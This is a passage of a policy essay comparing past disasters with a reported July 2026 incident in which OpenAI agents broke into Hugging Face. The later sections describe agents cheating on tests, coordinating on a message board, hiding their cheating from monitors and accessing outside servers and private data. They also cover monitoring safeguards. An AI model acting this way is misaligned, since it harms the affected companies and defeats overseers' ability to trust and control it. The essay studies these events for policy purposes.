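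A pause is especially vulnerable to this, because the losses it causes grow every month and governments must keep choosing to enforce it. A law with an agency to enforce it is more likely to last. Downs observed that the institutions and programmes created while attention is high almost always persist, and often still have some effect after the public has lost interest. American governments also tend to create and reorganise agencies mostly when public concern is at its peak or just after. For AI, lasting change therefore depends more on passing a statute and staffing an agency in the first year or so than on keeping the public frightened for ten years.

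Critics of Downs add that he neglected the ways attention can be sustained, and that one issue can revive interest in another. Attention to AI is easier to sustain in some ways, because new models keep appearing and each incident is a chance to bring up the last one. A dispute about jobs or electricity prices could also put AI back on the agenda, even if nobody were thinking about safety.

But a rule can stop working while it is still in force. For example, a testing requirement that applies above a fixed amount of computing power will miss a growing number of dangerous models as developers learn to produce the same abilities with less computing power. An agency that survives after the public loses interest would also need the authority to change its own thresholds, which legislators are often reluctant to grant.

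### Is a disaster needed at all?

Some people who want AI development stopped think a disaster isn't needed to bring this about. Concern has grown quickly since the start of 2026 without one, and job losses might create the political will for restraint even if no AI system ever escaped control. They think most people care about the danger but haven't been paying attention or don't yet understand it, and that existing evidence can change both.

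They also object to the usual comparisons with accidents and terrorist attacks. In most of those cases politicians could safely wait, because their own lives were not at stake and the worst they faced was public anger. AI could kill them too, possibly without a smaller disaster first. A leader who understood this would treat AI like a possible war with a rival power, which sensible leaders take seriously before they lose a city.

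The usual reply is that most people find it hard to learn from history, and harder still to learn from abstract predictions, but change their minds when something visceral happens to them. Some who argue this think a realistic scenario, a film or even a video game could have enough emotional force to change minds without real deaths.

The evidence partly supports both views. Amodei changed position without a disaster, and the sceptics in the study thought test results would change their views nearly as much as two disasters would. But these people were unusually attentive, and the governments that heard Amodei's appeal in September did not quickly agree on anything. If leaders would have chosen restraint within a few years anyway, a disaster deserves less credit for it.

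Nuclear weapons are the favourite precedent for acting on foresight, because governments understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had detonated one. The American government first used that foresight to build the bomb. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but they could not agree on the details.

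## What did past disasters do to the larger danger behind them?

Five past disasters each pointed to a larger danger: the birth defects caused by the drug thalidomide, the accidents at the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl nuclear plants, the bombing of Hiroshima, the attacks of 11 September 2001, and COVID-19. The larger danger is a worse event of the same general kind, such as nuclear war after Hiroshima or a deadlier pandemic after COVID-19. For each disaster, we can ask what changed, how fast, whether the larger danger fell, and whether rivalry grew.

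| Disaster | A major early response | Time taken | Larger danger afterwards | Rivalry between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide (banned 1961) | US law requiring proof that drugs work | 11 months | Fell | No effect |
| Three Mile Island (1979) | Industry inspection body | 9 months | Fell | No effect |
| Chernobyl (1986) | Treaty on reporting accidents | 5 months | Fell | Eased slightly |
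| Hiroshima (1945) | Plan for international control, which failed | 10 months | Rose | Grew sharply |
| 11 September (2001) | Patriot Act | 6 weeks | Disputed | Wars, but no great-power race |
| COVID-19 (2020) | International pandemic agreement | 5 years | Probably little changed | Grew |

### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie-Grünenthal introduced thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The United States avoided the worst of the harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the drug. Even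 so, about 20,000 Americans had taken it in an unregulated trial by 1962.

Under the law of 1938, a company could start selling a new drug unless the FDA acted within 60 days to stop it. The Kefauver-Harris amendments, which President Kennedy signed in October 1962, required manufacturers to prove scientifically that a drug was effective as well as safe, according to the FDA's history of the law. They also covered drugs already on sale. Through the 1960s, government contractors retested drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938, according to the Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024).

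Congress's response to the disaster caused by one sedative is the best precedent for effective restraint, because the new rules applied to every drug. They could therefore prevent disasters that had nothing to do with pregnancy.

Luck played a part in this. *Orphans in the Market* describes how Senator Estes Kefauver wrote his bill largely to lower drug prices and could not find enough votes. After thalidomide, Congress removed most of the measures on price competition and passed what was left in a heavily revised form. As Kingdon's theory would predict, a bill was ready when the policy window opened, but Kefauver had designed it for a different problem.

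The amendments also had drawbacks. They made clinical trials more rigorous and more expensive, and in the following years people began to speak of "orphaned" drugs, which companies neglect because too few patients need them. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* is harsher, calling the amendments crisis-driven panic that made misleading animal tests the standard. Thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals, so a similar drug could have passed those tests. That is a good argument for better tests, but it does little to show that the old 60-day rule was safer. A compulsory test for AI models could also let a dangerous model pass.

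Other countries tightened their rules at about the same time. Britain set up a Committee on the Safety of Drugs and the "yellow card" scheme for reporting side effects, as *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)* describes. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* credits the tragedy with making such reporting systematic. No government feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage by selling untested sedatives, and the FDA already had staff and the power to refuse a drug. A drug harms only the people who take it and any children they are carrying, so companies can try it on a small group first. But an AI model might escape control inside the laboratory before anyone applied to release it.

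### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after its operators misread what was happening and shut off cooling water it needed. Little radiation escaped, and nobody has shown that it killed anyone. American regulators still demanded better training, control rooms and emergency plans. The power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

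The Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986 was far worse. The Soviet government disclosed it only after Swedish instruments detected the fallout two days later. By September, governments had agreed on one treaty that requires countries to report accidents whose radiation could cross a border, and another on emergency help. The broader Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994, but it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports and has no penalties.

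Cold War rivals accepted these treaties because each wanted to know about the other's fallout and neither had to give up a weapon. This is encouraging for narrow agreements on AI, such as a duty to report an agent that escapes onto foreign computers. It is weaker evidence that rivals would agree to stop building something each thinks it needs. A severe accident at any given reactor probably became less likely after 1986, although the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, showed how uneven the improvement had been.

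Fear of accidents also helped to slow the building of new reactors, and many countries burned coal instead. On a widely used estimate for Europe, coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, nearly all from air pollution. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If coal replaced 20 reactors that nobody built, the yearly cost would be

$$20 \times 8 \times 25 = 4{,}000 \text{ deaths}$$

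United Nations agencies and the affected governments estimated in 2005 that radiation from Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it. On these figures, the coal would kill as many people every year. The comparison is rough, because modern coal plants are cleaner and American utilities had begun cancelling reactors before 1979 because of their cost. But it shows how rules that reduce a frightening danger can increase a familiar one. A pause in AI could similarly lead to deaths by delaying medicines that would have saved lives. Those deaths would be a serious harm, though they would not by themselves make extinction more likely.

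### Hiroshima

The atomic bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of that year. Although the bombing was a deliberate act of war, it is relevant here because later versions of the technology could threaten civilisation and because the United States faced a determined rival.

American officials responded to the new danger by proposing an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, beginning with the uranium mines, so that no country could secretly build a bomb. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations. He added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators, and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

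The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons before agreeing on detailed inspections. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its own project while the Americans still had a monopoly. The Americans would have had to disarm under the Soviet plan with no way to know whether the other side was cheating. The talks had stalled by the end of 1946. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads.

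Nuclear danger rose enormously after 1945, but the sign of $\Delta$ for Hiroshima itself is uncertain when we compare it with a world in which the bomb existed and nobody had used it. An arms race was likely even if nobody had ever dropped an atomic bomb on a city, because the Soviet project had begun during the war, with help from spies in the American one, and the United States had already tested a bomb in New Mexico. Stalin sped up the Soviet project within weeks of Hiroshima, which suggests that the bombing increased the danger. But the horror of it may have made later leaders less willing to use the bomb, and no country has done so in war since Nagasaki, three days after Hiroshima.

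How well the Hiroshima case applies to AI depends on what the AI disaster shows. Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked as its makers intended, so other governments could see why they might want one. An AI agent that turned on its own developer would show that AI can act against its makers' intentions. A devastating cyberattack by a country using AI agents it fully controlled would be much more like Hiroshima.

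### 11 September

Congress authorised military force within days of the 2001 attacks, which killed almost 3,000 people, and within six weeks it had passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers of surveillance. This was securitization, meaning that leaders treated terrorism as a threat to national survival, which in their view justified secrecy and exceptional powers. In 2013 Birkland, in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, sorted official responses to disasters into five patterns:

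- policy changes abruptly, with little or no attempt to learn from the event
- an incomplete investigation states the obvious or protects officials
- policy changes, but the changes have little to do with what investigators recommend
- a careful investigation leads to no change
- a careful investigation leads to changes based on what it found

Only the last pattern is real learning. Birkland's example is the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, after which NASA inspected heat shields much more closely. His examples of two of the other patterns come from the response to 11 September. Congress passed the Patriot Act without any real analysis, and the government launched the Department of Homeland Security two days before it created the commission to investigate the attacks. Birkland also points out that Vice President Dick Cheney and his allies used the attacks to push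 for an invasion of Iraq, although Iraq had nothing to do with them.

The new Department of Homeland Security also did some harm. Birkland argued in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009) that the September 11 attacks had revealed failures of intelligence, military planning and immigration control. Emergency services had done fairly well in New York and at the Pentagon. Yet Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency into the new department and left out the FBI and CIA, which had far more power to prevent an attack. The emergency agency was too weak politically to resist. Money went to equipment for chemical and biological attacks, while preparation for floods and storms got less attention.

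The federal response to Hurricane Katrina in New Orleans in 2005 was slow and confused. The Bush administration argued that a storm of that size might have overwhelmed any agency, and Birkland accepts that this may be true. He also says that FEMA began to decline before the September 11 attacks, so the attacks were not the only cause. But they led to a reform that weakened the agency further, even though politicians had presented it as a way to make the country safer.

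It is hard to say whether the larger danger fell after the September 11 attacks. No attack on that scale has happened in the United States since, and better airline security and intelligence are probably part of the reason. But the wars that followed killed many times more people than the attacks did, and the group that became Islamic State grew out of the insurgency in Iraq.

This case suggests that a frightened government can act within weeks, so speed may be less of an obstacle to responding to an AI disaster than people expect. The choice of measures is less reassuring, because the government may adopt whatever its members already wanted. An AI disaster would most resemble this case if there were a human enemy to pursue, such as a hostile group that used AI to attack power stations.

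### COVID-19

COVID-19 killed far more people than the other disasters here put together. Governments acted quickly against the pandemic, closing schools and paying for vaccines that were ready within a year. They have been much slower to prepare for the next one. They have done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, plan how to distribute vaccines, test sewage for new pathogens, or clean indoor air with filters or ultraviolet light, even though these steps are fairly cheap.

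American states hold most of the legal power over public health, so they are a good place to look for lasting change. *Learning from Crisis* (Anderson, Albright and colleagues) examined COVID-19 legislation in all 50 states from 2020 to 2022 and analysed 373 public health bills in detail. The states enacted 68 of those bills, and only a handful of the 68 tried to improve the response to a future emergency. Some states became less prepared because they limited their governors' emergency powers or banned vaccine requirements.

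Party politics seems to have mattered more than the severity of the pandemic. States where more people had voted for Joe Biden in 2020 tended to introduce more bills, while case numbers and hospital admissions showed no clear relationship with how active a legislature was. Bills with sponsors from both parties passed 46 percent of the time (23 of 50), compared with 13 percent for bills with sponsors from only one party (40 of 307). Bipartisan bills may simply have been less controversial, so the gap does not show that adding a sponsor from the other party would have helped the other bills pass. The study also covers years when states were still fighting the pandemic, and some may have learned more since.

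Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but put off the hardest question, which was how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies make from them. The United States, which had already announced its withdrawal, left the organisation in January 2026. The American health department also cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines in August 2025, although these had been among the first to succeed against COVID-19.

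Scientists still disagree about whether the virus that causes COVID-19 spread from an animal or escaped from a laboratory. Tighter control of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous would make sense either way, since such an experiment could start a pandemic even if this one began at a market. But the dispute became partisan in the United States, and the United States and China blamed each other. President Trump eventually ordered a pause in federal funding for the riskiest of these experiments in May 2025, until a stricter policy was ready. If people cannot agree whether AI helped to cause an epidemic, sensible rules about AI could be delayed in the same way.

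### What comparative research finds

The most relevant comparative work is Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Shock*, a book of ten case studies on offshore oil, nuclear power and finance in the United States, Europe and Japan. Its contributors found responses that ran from cosmetic measures hiding inaction to tighter standards and reorganised agencies. Presenting the project three years earlier, Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, listed what separates significant change from the cosmetic kind:

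- how much work the government had already put into reforms that opponents had blocked
- how severe the harm was, and whether there were obvious villains and victims
- whether people thought the event had implications for them
- whether somebody had a persuasive account of what it meant
- whether similar events kept happening

Thalidomide meets most of these conditions. Fukushima illustrates the third, because Japanese planners had assumed that serious nuclear accidents happened in America or Russia. A legislator could similarly dismiss an AI disaster if it involved a foreign company or an unfamiliar type of model.

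Balleisen found that the process often takes a decade or more, since officials have to work out what went wrong and then write and apply the rules. The times in the table above are therefore a poor guide to the response lag, the time between a disaster and new measures taking effect. A ten-year lag is tolerable for oil rigs because they change slowly, but AI would go through many generations of models in that time, so the rules would come too late.

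Experts also make a difference. Birkland compared American policy on earthquakes and hurricanes. A national programme for reducing earthquake hazards began in 1977, but a comparable one for wind damage began only in 2004. He attributes the gap to California's community of earthquake specialists, who had long influenced policy there. Few voters demand better building codes in years without a disaster, so progress depends on people who keep working on the problem, as safety researchers would have to do for AI.

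Larger surveys give less reason for hope. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) tested whether natural disasters lead governments to prepare better for the next ones. They compared disasters in 85 countries in 2007–2011 with changes in policy between that period and 2011–2015. Governments had scored themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning. Most countries reported some progress, but those with more frequent or more severe disasters than usual reported no more than the rest, and if anything slightly less. The result held after the researchers controlled for income, starting scores and the type of disaster.

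Governments may overstate their progress when they assess themselves, and an earthquake has no manufacturer to regulate. The study is still a useful check on the assumption that more damage produces more reform. Chile and Japan suffered comparable disasters relative to their own histories, yet Chile reported large improvements and Japan hardly any.

Much of what follows a disaster seems to be an argument over what it meant. *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change* (Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti, 2026) reviewed 86 studies from the past two decades. Where a study described a crisis changing policy through ideas, the main mechanism was framing in just over 60 percent of cases and learning in about a quarter. Framing means persuading people to see an event in a particular way. In Sweden after Chernobyl, for example, framing gave a minority coalition a way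 to challenge the dominant one on nuclear policy. *Policymaking in times of crisis* (Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont, 2025) reached a compatible conclusion from 14 new studies, which found that lasting change depends on institutions, leaders and political incentives, and that responses are often symbolic.

### The trouble with famous cases

People remember disasters partly because of what followed, and this makes reform look more common than it is. Suppose that 20 out of 100 disasters lead to major reform. If historians write about all 20 of them, and about 10 of the other 80, then someone who reads all 30 histories will find reform in

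$$\frac{20}{20 + 10} \approx 67\%$$

of them, more than three times the true rate.

In *Recalibrating risk*, the closing chapter of their book, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) say they chose cases in which some change typically followed the crisis, because they wanted to know how rules change, not whether they do. They name mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples of crises without significant reform, and the Acid Rain Program of 1990, a US pollution-control scheme, as a reform without a preceding crisis. The review by Capano and colleagues has a similar limitation, because they searched for studies linking crises with policymaking or policy change. They found new or adjusted policies in 85 percent of the studies, but this is little evidence of how often an ordinary disaster leads to any.

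The five cases here are famous too, so they probably exaggerate how much an AI disaster would change, for better or worse. Severe events made no measurable difference in the 85-country study, and a similar outcome after an AI disaster deserves more weight than these cases suggest. The 10 percent chance of "little change" in the earlier worked example now looks low. Raising it would not affect $\Delta$ if the extra probability came from misdirected rules, because both outcomes leave the risk where it was. Taking it from restraint would make the disaster look worse, and taking it from racing would make it look better.

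### When the next accident could be the last

The most serious objection to these precedents is that none involved a technology whose next accident could kill everyone. Nuclear weapons come closest, but in 1945 the United States had only a few bombs, and the main fear was that governments would use them on purpose.

Past disasters are a better guide to how an AI disaster would lead to new rules than to whether those rules would reduce the larger danger. New rules depend on voters, companies, officials and the bills they have ready, and there is no obvious reason these would work completely differently for AI. But drugs and reactors became safer through repeated failure. Elixir Sulfanilamide, a poisonous medicine, killed more than 100 Americans in 1937 and led to the law of 1938, which Congress strengthened after thalidomide. Nuclear regulators learned from Three Mile Island, then Chernobyl,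 then Fukushima, and each time they could correct what they had missed. After a mid-sized AI disaster, the next failure might leave no chance to correct the rules, so the first set would have to prevent a failure that nobody had yet seen.

Even a response as good as the one to thalidomide might therefore reduce existential risk from AI by less than its success with drugs suggests. In the worked example, effective restraint halved the risk, and the total risk after a disaster was 9.75 percent. If restraint cut the risk by only a third and everything else stayed the same, the total would be about 10.2 percent, and the disaster would be a risk factor.

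On the other hand, leaders might be more careful than they have been about drugs or oil rigs if they know the next event could be the last. The nuclear record gives this idea some support, though the caution came slowly. By the 1950s, American and Soviet leaders understood that a war could destroy both countries, but they kept building bombs. They agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals and to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought them close to such a war. Both agreements came in 1963, nearly 18 years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and no country had used a nuclear weapon in war in between.

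## What happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026?

None of those five disasters involved AI. The closest thing to a test involving AI came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, whose website millions of developers use to share AI models and data. The break-in was far smaller than a mid-sized disaster. The agents took some private data and gained control of some servers, but the known damage was limited to computer systems. We can therefore learn something from the response about how companies and governments react when AI agents do things their developer did not intend, but much less about how they would react to thousands of deaths.

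### The breach

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the models as agents on hacking exercises, without some of the safeguards in its public products, because those would have hidden what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to cheat on the exercises by looking for the answers. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company, so this was misalignment rather than misuse.

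Some of the exercises may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93 percent of the exercises the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents also misunderstood how OpenAI's software would grade them, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

Chris Painter, the president of METR, later gave the Senate figures on the scale of the incident (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined a message board that agents had improvised, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. Painter said the agents also spent days trying to conceal their cheating. A few agents read the messages and declined to join in, and OpenAI found some that tried to stop others from moving private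 data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed this the next day, calling it an unprecedented cyber incident. The main events on either side of that disclosure were:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on frontier models |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face |
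| 23 July | Members of the House introduce two bills on frontier AI |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report |
| 3 September | State legislators publish a joint statement |
| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord at the White House, and a nonprofit sues OpenAI |
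| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing |
| 30 November | OpenAI's leaders propose limits on AI capability |
| 4 December | Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replies |

### What OpenAI did

OpenAI slowed down first, without being forced to. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company paused some aspects of training for about two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful attempts at a task. On 26 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff checked the new safeguards on smaller runs.

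OpenAI also now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the breach, uses tools in this kind of training or in tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it also reflects badly on OpenAI, which already had such monitors and was not running them on these tests.

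Outsiders have checked only part of this account. OpenAI asked two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their 91-page analysis covered only 7 to 13 July. METR said it had not assessed how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, or whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

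Before the breach, OpenAI had said in its voluntary Preparedness Framework that it would halt development of a model with "critical" hacking abilities until it had specified suitable safeguards. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that safety experts thought the breach showed a model at that level. OpenAI didn't answer when Platformer asked whether it agreed. The eventual pause may have been close to what the policy required, but OpenAI alone decided what the policy meant and when the pause could end.

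### Calls to pace development

A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Its central request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signers wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

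Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted 1,324 signers by 2 August, including senior figures such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of the rival lab Safe Superintelligence. Collecting that many names takes time, so the organisers may well have started before OpenAI disclosed anything. The breach probably made more people willing to sign, and it certainly affected Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who usually advocates moving fast. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

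In the prisoner's dilemma that headline refers to, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by defecting, whatever the others do. Labs that fear being overtaken are in roughly that position, which is why the employees appealed to a government.

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders made a more specific proposal. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab could pass one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

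Such an agreement needs a way to measure ability. They suggested an idea of Pachocki's, which is to use perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has $N$ words, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to word $i$ before seeing it. Then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always hesitated between ten equally likely words would have a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor would have a lower one. (Real models predict fragments of words, but the idea is the same.)

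Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make an agent much better at finishing tasks without making it much better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab could stay within the limit and keep building more capable agents.

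The breach makes that last objection more serious. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a reinforcement-learning run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the breach, and that the training had rewarded the cheating. A limit that encouraged more such training might make another breach more likely. Still, two rival labs were arguing in public about how to measure a limit, which is a more practical discussion than whether to have one.

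### Congress had bills ready

The best-known bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cites the breach as evidence that the danger is no longer theoretical. But the bill's text is dated 13 July, before either company had announced anything. The breach drew attention to a bill that Lieu had evidently already started work on, much as Kefauver had written his drug bill before the thalidomide disaster.

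The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules requiring large AI developers to be able to cut off users and shut their systems down. Developers would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The department could then order a shutdown or a milder measure after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask it to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

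The rules would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at market prices. They would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An incident would qualify in any of four ways:

- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from those monitoring it
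- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage

The bill might not have applied to the breach its sponsors cite. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. The government could argue that a test has to happen in a controlled environment, so this one stopped qualifying once the agents reached another company's servers. But the bill covers companies based on the technology they offer to others, and most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI used only internally. A court might have to decide whether the bill applies, or Congress could fix the wording.

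On the same day, Republican Jay Obernolte of California, Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and four other members introduced a second bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act (LegiScan, 2026). According to its full title, the bill would provide for risk oversight, transparency, independent evaluation and reporting. The House referred it to two committees.

Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, also wanted binding rules on AI, especially for national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity. He called for them in a 4 August statement from his office (2026), in which he also backed "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stronger measure, which would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

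The Senate's inquiries began seven weeks after the disclosure. According to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation on 10 September. The same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. According to the same report, lawmakers also seemed to be responding to Jacob Coxon, who had announced his resignation from Anthropic two days earlier. So the breach was not the only cause of what Congress did that month, and perhaps not the main one.

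Altman declined to appear at Hawley's hearing on 30 September, where the discussion was largely about who should pay for damage caused by AI. Hawley wanted companies to pay for any damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said existing laws on negligence, defective products and deceptive business practices might already apply. Criminal law is harder to use, because it often requires proof that a human intended the crime. Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it took reasonable care.

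Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, called the recent incidents warning shots and said humanity might be less lucky next time. He recommended independent evaluation throughout a model's development. Some senators worried that slowing AI development would help China, and others doubted it.

### A promise at the White House

The federal government's main policy on frontier models came seven weeks before the disclosure, so it was not a result of the breach. President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House) on 2 June. It directed federal agencies to strengthen their computer defences and to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. Under that arrangement, a developer could let the government examine a highly capable model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other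 trusted partners. The order specified that this part did not authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval of new models.

The White House did respond on 29 September. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and Brockman for OpenAI, joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection:

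- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members who receive reports and make sure that the company fixes problems

Under the accord, companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. The summer's incidents probably prompted this clause. By the time of the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

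The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might one day make sense to turn the measures into law, but they set no date or penalty. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord gives no agency the power to enforce it, though a company that broke its public promise might conceivably face a deception claim.

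Those who signed or promoted it disagreed about what it was. Amodei called it only a start, while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Trump also signed an executive order that day, and this one does bind federal agencies. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents. It has no effect on how anyone builds or tests a model.

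### States, courts and Australia

American states had fewer doubts about regulation. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI wrote that the agents' behaviour should be "a warning shot to us all". They feared for digital infrastructure and essential services if researchers could not reliably stop models from going rogue. State laws matter more when Congress does nothing, but not all of them resulted from the breach, since California's dates from September 2025.

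By November, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and a coalition of state attorneys general had opened inquiries, according to *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). The attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida were also acting individually, and California's had served a subpoena. A company that ignores a subpoena can be taken to court, but the subpoena only requires it to hand over evidence and doesn't require it to change its training plans.

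A lawsuit could go further. On 29 September a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. It is asking for a court order that would bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and it is not seeking damages. OpenAI acknowledges that the breach was serious but says the case is completely without merit. The order would give OpenAI a legal reason to contain its agents even if Congress never passed a law, but it would apply to only one company and one kind of harm.

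Australia was angry about a separate breach in June, when an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) quotes the prime minister calling the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The planned crackdown fits Balleisen's finding that people respond more strongly when they think an event has implications for them. The three-month delay is also a reason to be cautious about the whole record, because governments can't respond to incidents they haven't heard about.

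### Marketing, rogue agents or negligence?

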